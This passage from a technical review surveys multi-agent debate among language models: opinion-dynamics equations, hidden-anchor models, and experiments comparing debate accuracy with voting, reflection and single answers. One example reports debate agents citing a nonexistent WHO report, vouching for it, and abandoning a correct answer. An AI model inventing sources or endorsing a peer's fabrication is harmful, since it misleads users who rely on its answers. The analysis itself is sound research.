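Suppose agents working alone pick the favoured option 52.5% of the time. If the ratio is 0.5, the group's share settles at about 55%. If the ratio is 2, the share rises to near unanimity over the next five rounds (57%, 67%, 81%, 93% and 97%). In a small group, the change between these two behaviours is gradual and the early rounds depend heavily on chance, so the threshold is only approximate.

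The equation does not inherently favour error. If $h$ is larger than $\gamma/2$, the same process turns a slight lean towards the truth into a consensus on it. If the bias is larger and points the other way, the group converges on the mistake. Okawa suggests a higher temperature, fewer connections and less conformity as remedies, but all three would also weaken a correct consensus. The equation also assumes that ten peers exert twice the pressure of five, which may not hold for a language model reading a longer prompt.

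Most of Okawa's experiments used tasks without a right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should get a job like coordinating security. On these tasks $h$ is zero, and any preference for one answer is a bias. Groups of several different models became nearly unanimous at low temperature, even when the individual preference was weak, and were less unanimous at higher temperatures.

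Part of this effect can occur without debate. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the equation still gives near-unanimity at a low enough temperature, because a model with little randomness picks its favourite almost every time. Okawa also estimated $\lambda$ from the debates. On the Jane-or-John task, the estimate was negative for the GPT models, which should rule out amplification among them. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano still became nearly unanimous at low temperature, and low randomness seems to explain this better than conformity does. The evidence for conformity is stronger for Llama-405B, whose lean grew over several rounds at a fixed temperature, as the equation predicts.

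In one experiment, human judgements served as an approximate right answer. Six copies of GPT-3.5 chose the better of two chatbot replies, one by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4, in 148 comparisons. At low temperature, the group settled within a round or two on a preference for GPT-3.5's replies, and it matched the human judgements less often than at higher temperatures. This supports the idea that a shared bias can lower a debate's accuracy. But Okawa compared only different temperatures, not debate with a vote or a single answer, so the experiment doesn't establish any of the three claims about underperformance.

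Mixing models weakened the effect, because different models have different biases, which partly cancel. At one temperature and across a range of added biases, groups of three copies of the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama-405B or DeepSeek) ended with average scores between $-0.7$ and $0.5$. Groups with one of each model ended between $-0.5$ and $0.2$.

### What an anchor adds to the equations

None of these models includes a fixed reference outside the agents. Sociologists and statisticians have studied how such a reference changes a group since long before language models existed, mostly using opinions that vary continuously. Let $x_i(k)$ be the probability that agent $i$ assigns to the right answer at round $k$.

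In DeGroot's model, which Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace back to the psychologist John French, each agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions it sees:

$$x_i(k+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k).$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive or zero and sum to one for each agent, so each new opinion is a weighted average of earlier ones and can't leave the range in which the group started. If the group reaches consensus, the final opinion is a weighted average of the first opinions, and each agent's share in it depends on its position in the network. Proskurnikov and Tempo work out an example in which agent 2 sees everyone, while agents 1 and 3 each see only themselves and agent 2. The agents' shares are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. If the three start at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, they agree on 0.56, a little below the plain average of 0.60,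 because the best-connected agent is the most mistaken.

The averaging also depends on agents reading each other's beliefs correctly, and language conveys beliefs imperfectly. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief as a number outside the language model. One model call put the number into words, another turned the words back into a number, and a fixed formula updated the listeners' beliefs. Twenty easily swayed agents with an average belief of 0.50 should have settled near 0.50. They did with GPT-5.4, but they settled at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout, because the misreadings were slightly biased in the same direction and nothing corrected the drift. The topic was a fictional policy with no right answer, but the same small error, repeated in every message, could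 also move a group away from a fact.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model supplies such a pull, towards each agent's own first opinion. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives the equation as

$$x_i(k+1)=s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(k)+(1-s_i)\,x_i(0).$$

The susceptibility $s_i$ ranges from 0, for an agent that never changes its opinion, to 1, for an agent that follows DeGroot's rule. If each of the three agents gives equal weight to all three opinions and $s_i$ is 0.5, they end at 0.75, 0.45 and 0.60. They keep half of their initial disagreement, and their average is still 0.60.

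This is an internal anchor, and it can only preserve the information the agents started with. Swapping the labels of the right and wrong answers would leave the equation unchanged, so it can't favour either answer. Agents that all start at 0.3 stay at 0.3. The anchor helps when the debate would otherwise drift towards error, but it also holds the group back when the debate is improving its answers.

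Hegselmann and Krause put the truth itself into the equation. Their earlier model, without the truth, is a version of DeGroot's in which agents ignore opinions too far from their own. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*, show that such a group always stops moving after a finite number of steps, but possibly in several separate camps. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, then let some agents feel an extra pull. In the notation of *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (2017),

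$$x_i(k+1)=\alpha_i A+(1-\alpha_i)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal N_i|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}x_j(k),$$

where $A$ is the true value, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the pull, and $\mathcal N_i$ is the set of agents whose opinions are close enough for agent $i$ to take seriously, including itself. An agent with a positive $\alpha_i$ is a "truth seeker".

Swapping the labels now changes the result, because $A$ marks one answer as right. Hegselmann and Krause prove that if every agent is a truth seeker, even a weak one, the group reaches consensus on the truth under mild conditions. Under narrower conditions, a single truth seeker can lead the whole group to the truth. They also conjectured that truth seekers always reach the truth, even when other agents in the group are not truth seekers, and *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves this. The other agents can stay wrong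 if their opinions are too far from the truth seekers'.

These theorems describe the long run, but debates between language models last only a few rounds. If all agents start at 0.3, the truth is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after three rounds they have reached only 0.49. The pull could come from an external anchor, like a printed table of rotation periods, or from an agent's own ability to rework an arithmetic problem; the equation does not specify which. If the table is wrong, its value replaces $A$ in the equation and the group converges on the wrong value.

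The table compares these cases using the flip rule. In each row, some agents flip as before and the rest follow an anchor. All groups start at 70% accuracy, and the figures are the accuracies at which they settle.

| What happens in each round | Debate drifts down ($v=0.2$, $r=0.3$) | Debate drifts up ($v=0.1$, $r=0.4$) |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Half of the agents return to their first answers | 66.7% | 73.3% |
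| A fifth of the agents adopt the answer of a correct reference | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| A fifth of the agents adopt the answer of a faulty reference | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Returning to first answers moves both groups closer to 70%, one from below and the other from above. Only the correct reference raises the left-hand group above its starting point, but it would not make up for the harmful flips in that column if it reached fewer than one agent in seven per round.

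### A test on debates between language models

Akbar and colleagues found that groups with some stubborn agents closely matched the Friedkin–Johnsen predictions, but they had built the pull towards first opinions into the agents. Pokharel and Dantu, in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested whether ordinary debates follow these equations. In each debate, three copies of the same model read a list of symptoms, and each gave its five most likely diseases out of 42, with a probability for each. Each agent saw the answer of one neighbour in a ring and revised its own answer five times. They ran these debates with three different models, each on ten cases, three times per case, for a total of 90 debates.

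Under the DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen model, no agent's probability for the right disease can rise above the group's highest value at round 0. In practice, agents' probabilities often left the range of the group's starting values. In one debate among copies of Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID, the right diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Llama's agents left the starting range by more than 0.10 in 77% of debates, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

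Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a "hidden anchor" $b_i$, a fixed belief inside each agent that its first answer may not reveal:

$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)-\alpha\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_i}\bigl(x_i(k)-x_j(k)\bigr)-\beta_i\bigl(x_i(k)-b_i\bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pull of the neighbours and $\beta_i$ the pull of the hidden belief. With $\beta_i=0$ this is DeGroot's model, and with $b_i$ equal to the first opinion it is Friedkin and Johnsen's. A model with more adjustable numbers fits old data better, so they estimated those numbers from two debates on a case and used them to predict the third. On the scale they used, 1 is a perfect prediction of each round's changes and 0 is no better than guessing the average change.

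| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor clearly improves predictions for Llama, makes no real difference for Qwen and makes predictions much worse for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu write that the positive result "rests on one model", and that they inferred the anchor from the agents' answers without finding it inside the model. The classical equations also do poorly, and even where they win, they predict little of what happens from one round to the next.

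The comparison also leaves out a rival explanation that requires no hidden belief. If two agents each give a diagnosis a probability of 0.6 and treat each other's view as independent evidence, as in Estornell and Liu's formula, both should move to about 0.69, which is above the starting range. Okawa's equation can also give values outside that range.

Nobody chose or checked this kind of hidden anchor, and it may be sound medical knowledge or a misconception from training. Llama showed the clearest sign of a hidden anchor and was also the least accurate model. In the last round, the group's average opinion favoured the right disease in 43% of debates for Llama and 57% for each of the other two models.

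## Experiments that follow accuracy from round to round

A simple test of debate is to score the group's vote at round 0 and again after each revision. If the experimenter also scores one model alone, the test can show whether debate ends below the initial vote or below a single model's accuracy. It can't separate the effect of reading peers' answers from that of a second attempt without a reflection control, in which agents reconsider only their own answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), the vote of five agents on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 76.22% to 77.35% after a round of debate, and it rose to the same figure when the agents only reconsidered their own answers. The cause of a fall in accuracy can be unclear for the same reason. In *The Cost of Consensus*, the accuracy of a group of Ministral-3-8B agents went from 27.7% to 18.3% and then 20.7% over three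 rounds of debate on hard arithmetic, but these figures alone don't show how much of the loss came from reading other agents' answers. Most of the experiments below have no reflection control.

### Ten groups built from three models

Wynn and colleagues worked with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which score 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU when they answer alone. They formed ten groups of three agents, of which three consisted of copies of one model and seven were mixed. Each group answered 100 questions per task and revised its answers twice, and Wynn and colleagues averaged the results over five random samples of questions. The prompt for revising closely follows that of Du and colleagues. These are the results for the groups of copies:

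| Three copies of | Task | One answer | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 41.6% | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 34.0% | 33.6% | 24.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 34.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 57.0% | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 55.6% | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 76.4% | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 75.6% | 74.8% |
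| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 82.6% | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.4% |

Accuracy after debate was lower than the vote's in six of these nine cases. Llama's accuracy fell by three to five points on every task but stayed above that of a single copy, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed.

Debate ended with lower accuracy than a single answer in three of the nine cases. The gaps for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU (0.4 points) and Mistral on CommonsenseQA (2.2 points) are smaller than the reported errors, so only Mistral on MMLU is a clear case. There, a vote among three copies was no more accurate than one copy, so debate had no gain from voting to lose. The accuracy after debate, 24.4%, is about what guessing would score with four options per question. Random switching between answers would be enough to produce that score, even without a shared misconception. Answers that the scoring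 software couldn't read would also lower it.

The mixed groups lost accuracy more often. Each cell shows the vote at round 0 and the result after debate:

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0% | 82.6 → 81.0% | 93.6 → 94.6% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4% | 65.0 → 68.0% | 88.4 → 92.8% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4% | 82.8 → 80.8% | 93.4 → 93.0% |
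| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4% | 65.8 → 58.8% | 90.2 → 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2% | 51.8 → 43.6% | 82.6 → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8% | 40.0 → 28.0% | 61.0 → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4% | 57.8 → 63.4% | 86.8 → 90.2% |

Across all ten groups and three tasks, debate ended below the vote in 21 of 30 cases. In 17 of those 21, the group also finished below its strongest member answering alone. In ten of the 17, however, the vote had already been below that member, usually because weaker models had outvoted it. In the other seven, the vote had matched or beaten the strongest member, and the exchange itself brought the group below it, by less than two points in five cases. The results are therefore much better evidence that debate ends below the vote than that it ends below the strongest member answering alone.

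The most striking drop was in the group of one Llama and two Mistrals on MMLU. Its accuracy fell 12 points to 28.0%, which is lower than even Mistral scores alone.

Wynn and colleagues conclude that a weak model can do harm even when stronger models outnumber it. Their group of two Llamas and one Mistral supports this, since it lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points on each task, about twice as much as three Llamas did. But with two copies of GPT-4o-mini in the majority, the losses were too small to distinguish from chance on any single task.

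The effect of debate depended as much on the task as on the group. On CommonsenseQA, all ten groups lost accuracy, by 3.4 points on average. The average loss was the same on MMLU, but on GSM8K the groups gained an average of 0.3 points. The accuracy of a group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas rose from 88.4% to 92.8% on GSM8K, almost matching GPT-4o-mini alone. A plausible reason is that an agent can rework a word problem to see which solution is right, but can't calculate the answer to a question about everyday associations.

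### What the agents changed

Wynn and colleagues also sorted the revisions by whether the answer was right before and after. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. More agents went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and the share of these changes that went from right to wrong was larger in the second revision than in the first. These are counts, and groups that are mostly right have more right answers to lose, so the difference doesn't by itself show that agents are more easily persuaded to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

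An agent with the right answer was most likely to change it when no other agent shared it, and less likely the more peers agreed. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to social influence, which is probably part of the cause, but the pattern would also appear without any influence. When only one agent answers correctly, the question tends to be hard and the agent may have been lucky, so a second attempt would often produce a different answer even if the agent saw no peers' answers.

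In a further experiment, meant to make the agents give more weight to accuracy, a new prompt told each agent to maximise its payoff, which was a fixed amount for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Harmful flips did not become noticeably rarer, and in many cases they became more common. This suggests that the lack of an instruction to put accuracy before agreement was not the only cause of the flips.

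### Losses concentrated in mathematics

Choi and colleagues' experiments, which supplied the accuracy curves for the martingale theory, also allow a three-way comparison. Five copies of a model debated for two, three or five rounds, and each saw all the others' answers. The figures below give the accuracy of the final vote, not of the average agent.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: one answer | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | Vote | Llama3.1-8B: one answer | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | Vote |
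|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 79.3% | 78.0% | 87.3% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 82.0% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 47.6% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 63.0% | 69.3% |
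| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 49.7% | 50.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 52.3% | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Choi and colleagues write that debate "consistently outperforms the single-agent baseline". For Llama this holds on all seven tasks and for every number of rounds tested, although two of the margins after five rounds are tiny. Qwen's average accuracy is above that of a single answer after two rounds, but below it after three (71.1%) and five (70.5%). All three of Qwen's averages are below the accuracy of the vote.

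Qwen's deficit comes almost entirely from arithmetic. Without that task, its average after five rounds is 71.1%, slightly above the 70.5% for one answer. On the five tasks that involve no calculation, two rounds of debate average 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, so the exchange may have helped a little there. The formal logic scores are somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports one of them as 55.6% in one table and 52.4% in another.

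This is nearly the reverse of what Wynn and colleagues found, since their groups held up best on mathematics. Qwen's arithmetic results may help explain the difference. After five rounds, the average agent was right on 49.4% of the questions, while the group's vote was right on 67.0%. The vote could be that far ahead only if the agents' errors were scattered, which suggests slips or incomplete answers more than a shared mistake. Choi and colleagues limited every response to 512 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), and an agent that works through several solutions before giving its own may reach that limit before it finishes. When each agent saw only some of the others' responses, the group still scored 79.0% after five rounds. Shorter prompts and weaker peer influence could each explain that.

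Centralised debate, in which one agent collects the others' answers and writes the update, did worse in Choi and colleagues' experiments. Its average accuracy was below that of a single answer for both models at every debate length, ranging from 65.5% to 66.7% for Qwen and from 56.7% to 60.9% for Llama. On professional medicine, Llama fell from 74.4% for a single answer to 58.5% after five rounds. The central agent has no information that the others lack, so it isn't a fixed reference, and any error it makes can reach the whole group.

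The differences shrink with larger models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 93.7% on GSM8K after five rounds of debate and 94.3% by vote. Its single-answer score of 75.7% is lower than the 7B version's, probably because of unreadable answers, so the apparent 18-point gain from debate over a single answer is unreliable. After three rounds, three GPT-4 agents scored within 1.6 points of their vote on four tasks. Choi and colleagues give no single-answer score for GPT-4.

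### Debates that continue after agreement

In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) let debates run for seven turns. In each turn, three agents spoke one after another, each playing an expert that a language model had invented for the question. Each agent either accepted the current solution or proposed another, and the group voted at the end of the turn. In 99% of cases the agents first reached agreement within two turns, so most of each debate took place after they had agreed. Every prompt still included the instruction to "improve the current solution".

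The agents already respond to one another in turn 1, and the experiment has no single-model baseline. It therefore compares a long debate with a short one and doesn't directly test whether debate ends with lower accuracy than the vote, reflection or one answer.

On all ten tasks, more solutions got worse than got better between the first and last turns. The imbalance was greatest for summarising, paraphrasing and translating, where between 54% and 70% of solutions got worse. But the score for those tasks measures similarity to a reference text, so a harmless change of wording can count as a loss. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, 11.8% of answers got worse and 6.1% improved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 59 answers got worse and 55 improved, a negligible difference.

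Becker and colleagues report accuracies for MMLU-Pro under two decision rules. Under "consensus", the agents edit a common draft instead of voting.

| Model | Decision rule | Turn 1 | Turn 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Voting | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Consensus | 59.7% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Voting | 42.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Consensus | 43.6% | 41.2% |

All four scores fell. Under voting, the larger model lost slightly more than the smaller one, so the effect isn't confined to the smallest models. Llama's largest single loss, 2.3 points, came at the beginning.

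One of the published debates shows how a group can abandon a right answer. The question asks what percentage of Chinese children aged 13 to 15 had recently been in a fight as of 2015, and the group votes for the correct answer, 19%. An agent in the role of a health researcher then cites a nonexistent World Health Organization (WHO) report for that year as giving 29%. The agent playing a WHO data analyst vouches for the report, and in the next turn all three agents agree on 29%. The real survey data would have exposed the invention, but the agents could not distinguish a made-up citation from a real one using the debate alone.

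To find out what goes wrong more generally, eight people with expertise in language processing read excerpts from 170 debates whose scores had fallen, and could give each excerpt several labels. They marked a lack of progress in 60 excerpts, poor feedback in 45, a lack of clarity in 43, and logical errors and gaps in knowledge in 28 each. They found none of the listed problems in 29. Only one person read each excerpt, so agreement between readers can't be checked. The readers also didn't label debates whose scores had not fallen, and repetition might be just as common in those. Becker and colleagues point out that a lack of progress can't lower a score unless a debater also changes the answer.

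The paper tests two ways to repair a debate after a turn makes the solution worse. One adds a fourth agent that advises the others, and the other discards the turn and generates it again. The first test used the answer key to identify such turns. Out of 373 debates on MMLU-Pro, an average of 49.0 got worse at some point without repair, 39.7 with the adviser and 35.7 with regeneration. The adviser prevented about 19% of cases, less than the 31% reported in the abstract.

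Without an answer key, a language model has to detect the bad turns. The detector was the same model as the agents, and only 15% of the turns it flagged were actually bad. With this detector, Llama's accuracy loss under voting shrank from 4.7 points to 3.1 with the adviser and 2.6 with regeneration, but under consensus both repairs made the loss larger. For Qwen with the adviser, Becker and colleagues report a loss of only 0.08 points, but the accuracies they give, 40.21% and 39.41%, differ by 0.80 points. The final accuracy is also close to the 39.23% reached without any repair. A detector that shares the agents' knowledge seems to do little to prevent these losses.

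In a supplementary run with gpt-5-mini, a newer model, accuracy on 355 MMLU-Pro questions appeared to fall from 58.9% to 29.9%, but a fault in the scoring seems more likely than a real collapse. To produce these figures, the group would have had to abandon all 209 of its right answers while correcting 106 of its 146 wrong ones. Becker and colleagues don't explain the pattern.

### More rounds compared with more agents

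*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rounds and the number of agents separately. With Llama3.1-8B on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy declined slightly after the first few rounds. With a vision-language model on mathematical questions about images, it fluctuated without a clear trend. By contrast, going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH and from 66.6% to 70.2% on the image questions, though not steadily.

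*L-MAD* (2026) found the same contrast in legal reasoning, where accuracy gradually fell with more rounds and rose modestly with more agents. The theory of neutral debate predicts this contrast. Choi and colleagues also cite a comparison of decision rules by Kaesberg and colleagues in which more rounds lowered performance.

Li and colleagues also provide some of the broadest evidence that debate does not generally end below the accuracy of a single answer. They tested five text models on seven sets of questions, usually 500 per set. Ordinary debate with three agents averaged 1.0 to 2.9 points higher than a single answer for all five models. It also averaged higher than self-consistency with five samples for four of the five, by at most 1.3 points.

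GPQA was the exception among the seven sets. Debate scored below a single answer there for all five models, by 0.9 to 3.8 points, and also below self-consistency. Single answers on GPQA were right only 31% to 42% of the time. Each gap is small, but their consistency suggests that debate may be less useful when agents are wrong on most questions.

Assigned disagreement did much worse than ordinary debate. In this design, one agent must contradict the other, even when the other is right. For every text model, average accuracy was 1.7 to 12.9 points lower than with a single answer.

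Of 100 failed debates that Li and colleagues examined by hand, 65 were cases of "collective delusion", in which agents reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer appeared during the debate but was not chosen as the final answer. Debate did not necessarily cause all 65 collective delusion failures, because a vote would also have failed if all the agents began with the same false assumption.

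### Newer and stronger models

The clear drops in accuracy so far come mostly from debates between models with seven or eight billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. Researchers have since tracked debates between newer models, including some of the strongest of 2026, and most of those groups became more accurate or stayed level.

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, groups of GPT-5.4-mini agents debated 200 questions from MMLU-Pro. The accuracy of their majority answer rose from 71.5% to 76.0%, with ten corrections and one change from right to wrong. Nine of the corrections came in the first round and the change to a wrong answer came in the third, so the later rounds produced no net gain. Gemini 3 Flash likewise lost a right majority in only 0.5% of debates. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4-mini would rarely lose a right majority, because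 earlier probes suggested that it responds to arguments rather than to how many peers support them. The result confirms their prediction but doesn't show that new models in general behave this way.

*When Order Matters* (2026) includes a pilot with 50 of the hardest GPQA questions, in which three agents spoke in sequence. The accuracy of the majority answer and the rate of unanimous agreement both rose over the first four rounds and then levelled off. This result is more favourable than Li and colleagues' result on GPQA, but it comes from far fewer questions.

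*Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro* (2026) combined GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 for a physics competition. A vote of the three models scored 79.5%, against 72.0% for a single model. Only the disputed questions went on to debate, and further rounds produced no net gain in correct answers.

Models often score too high on standard tests for a change in accuracy to be measured. On GSM8K, the strong models in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) scored 99.0% both by vote and after five rounds of debate. On MMLU, they scored 94.4% by vote and 93.8% after debate, a difference well within chance for a test of about 200 questions. Even small models can score this high. Most of the 23 open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) answered at least 96% of its mathematics questions correctly on their own. Mistral-7B was an exception,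 scoring 7% alone, 9% with debate and 18% with a vote of nine samples.

Newer models can still lose accuracy through debate. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B debated whether given answers were correct and scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy. The debate ended immediately if all three agreed at the start, so the whole loss came from groups that began split. In 35% to 40% of those groups, the agent with the right verdict switched to the others' verdict. The best mixed group, which added two weaker models to Qwen3-4B, scored 3.3 points below Qwen3-4B alone.

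*Silent Dissent* (2026) found a much larger fall when three copies of a model debated up to 400 factual questions. Qwen3.6-27B's stated answers were 78% correct after the first round, 30% after the second and 44% after the third. The paper also used the model's internal activity to measure which candidate answer it favoured, and this was still the correct one 66% to 69% of the time in the later rounds. In a related test with the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, agents that saw every earlier round word for word began to reply "correct" or "identical" by the third round instead of naming an answer. Some of the larger model's fall may also have come from agents that kept their answers but stopped stating them.

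## Experiments that compare debate with the same models working alone

A reflection control is a fair test of debate only if the agents working alone get the same number of revisions and the same final vote. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy could come from the extra attempts rather than the messages.

Some researchers instead compare debate with a larger vote. Three agents that each give an answer and revise it twice produce nine answers, so the researchers sample nine independent answers and take the most common one. This shows whether debate is more accurate than voting when both produce the same number of answers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the messages, because the models in the vote never revise their answers.

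### When revising alone made models worse

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models review their own answers, describe any problems and answer again. The models got no hint about whether they had been right. Accuracy fell for each of these models on both tasks:

| Model | Task | First answer | One revision | Two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
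| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Wrong options in CommonsenseQA often look relevant to the question, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a prompt to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them.

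They also repeated the debate of Du and colleagues with the same prompt, but on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of a hundred. Three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two revisions. A single answer scored 76.7%, a vote among three answers 82.5%, and a vote among nine 88.2%. Debate was therefore more accurate than a single answer and about as accurate as a vote among three, but well below a vote among nine, which is the number of answers the debate used.

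A reflection control would often have been easy to beat with the models of 2023, but is much harder to beat with some newer models and prompts.

### Debate among ten copies of a model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna tested groups of ten copies of one model. Each copy revised its answer twice, each time after reading the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in grade-school word problems with larger and more unusual ones, and from MMLU-Hard, a set of five difficult MMLU subjects that includes college physics and formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, and every other test used 100 questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran each test three times.

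Besides a reflection control, the experiment included a control in which agents read their peers' reasoning about other problems. Their prompts were still long and full of other agents' text, but contained no opinions on the question they had to answer.

| Task | Model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated messages | Revising alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
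| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate ended with lower accuracy than reflection in all six cases, though Llama's two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each agent had to read nine messages.

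Ministral scored lower on GSM-Hard with debate (20.7 ± 4.6) than with a single answer (24.7 ± 4.9), but the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals are also too narrow as a guide to other questions, because they were calculated as if three runs on the same 100 questions were 300 different questions. The evidence that debate did worse than reflection is firmer, since the gap was between 23 and 34 points in each of the three runs.

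More than half of Ministral's loss also appeared when the messages had nothing to do with the problem. The group's score fell from 48.3% to 31.3% with unrelated messages and to 20.7% with messages about the question. Qwen did better on GSM-Hard with unrelated messages than with relevant ones or alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna think it may have picked up useful arithmetic steps from the unrelated messages.

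Debate more than doubled Qwen's single-answer score on GSM-Hard, but so did revision without debate. Some of the gain probably came from the first prompt, which asked for at most four lines. With ten times the token limit and instructions to check its work, one Qwen agent scored 43.5% in a single answer. One Llama agent scored 40.0% under the same conditions, about the same as ten Llama agents in debate. Huang and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a weak first prompt can make revision look more useful than it is.

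Qwen's six-point loss on MMLU-Hard in the table disappeared when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7. Reflection dropped to 60.0%, and debate scored 61.7%. On GSM-Hard, reflection stayed slightly ahead of debate at the higher temperature. Showing each Qwen agent only two or four peers instead of nine made little difference to accuracy on either task.

### What the flip rates predict

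Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often right agents turned wrong ($v$) and wrong agents turned right ($r$) in the last revision. If those rates stayed constant, the flip rule says that the average agent's accuracy would settle at $r/(r+v)$:

| Task | Model | $v$ | $r$ | Predicted resting point | Average agent after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.188 | 73.2% | 56.1% |
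| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 0.700 | 0.107 | 13.3% | 14.4% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.109 | 0.080 | 42.3% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.129 | 0.189 | 59.4% | 59.9% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 0.148 | 0.177 | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.214 | 0.158 | 42.5% | 43.8% |

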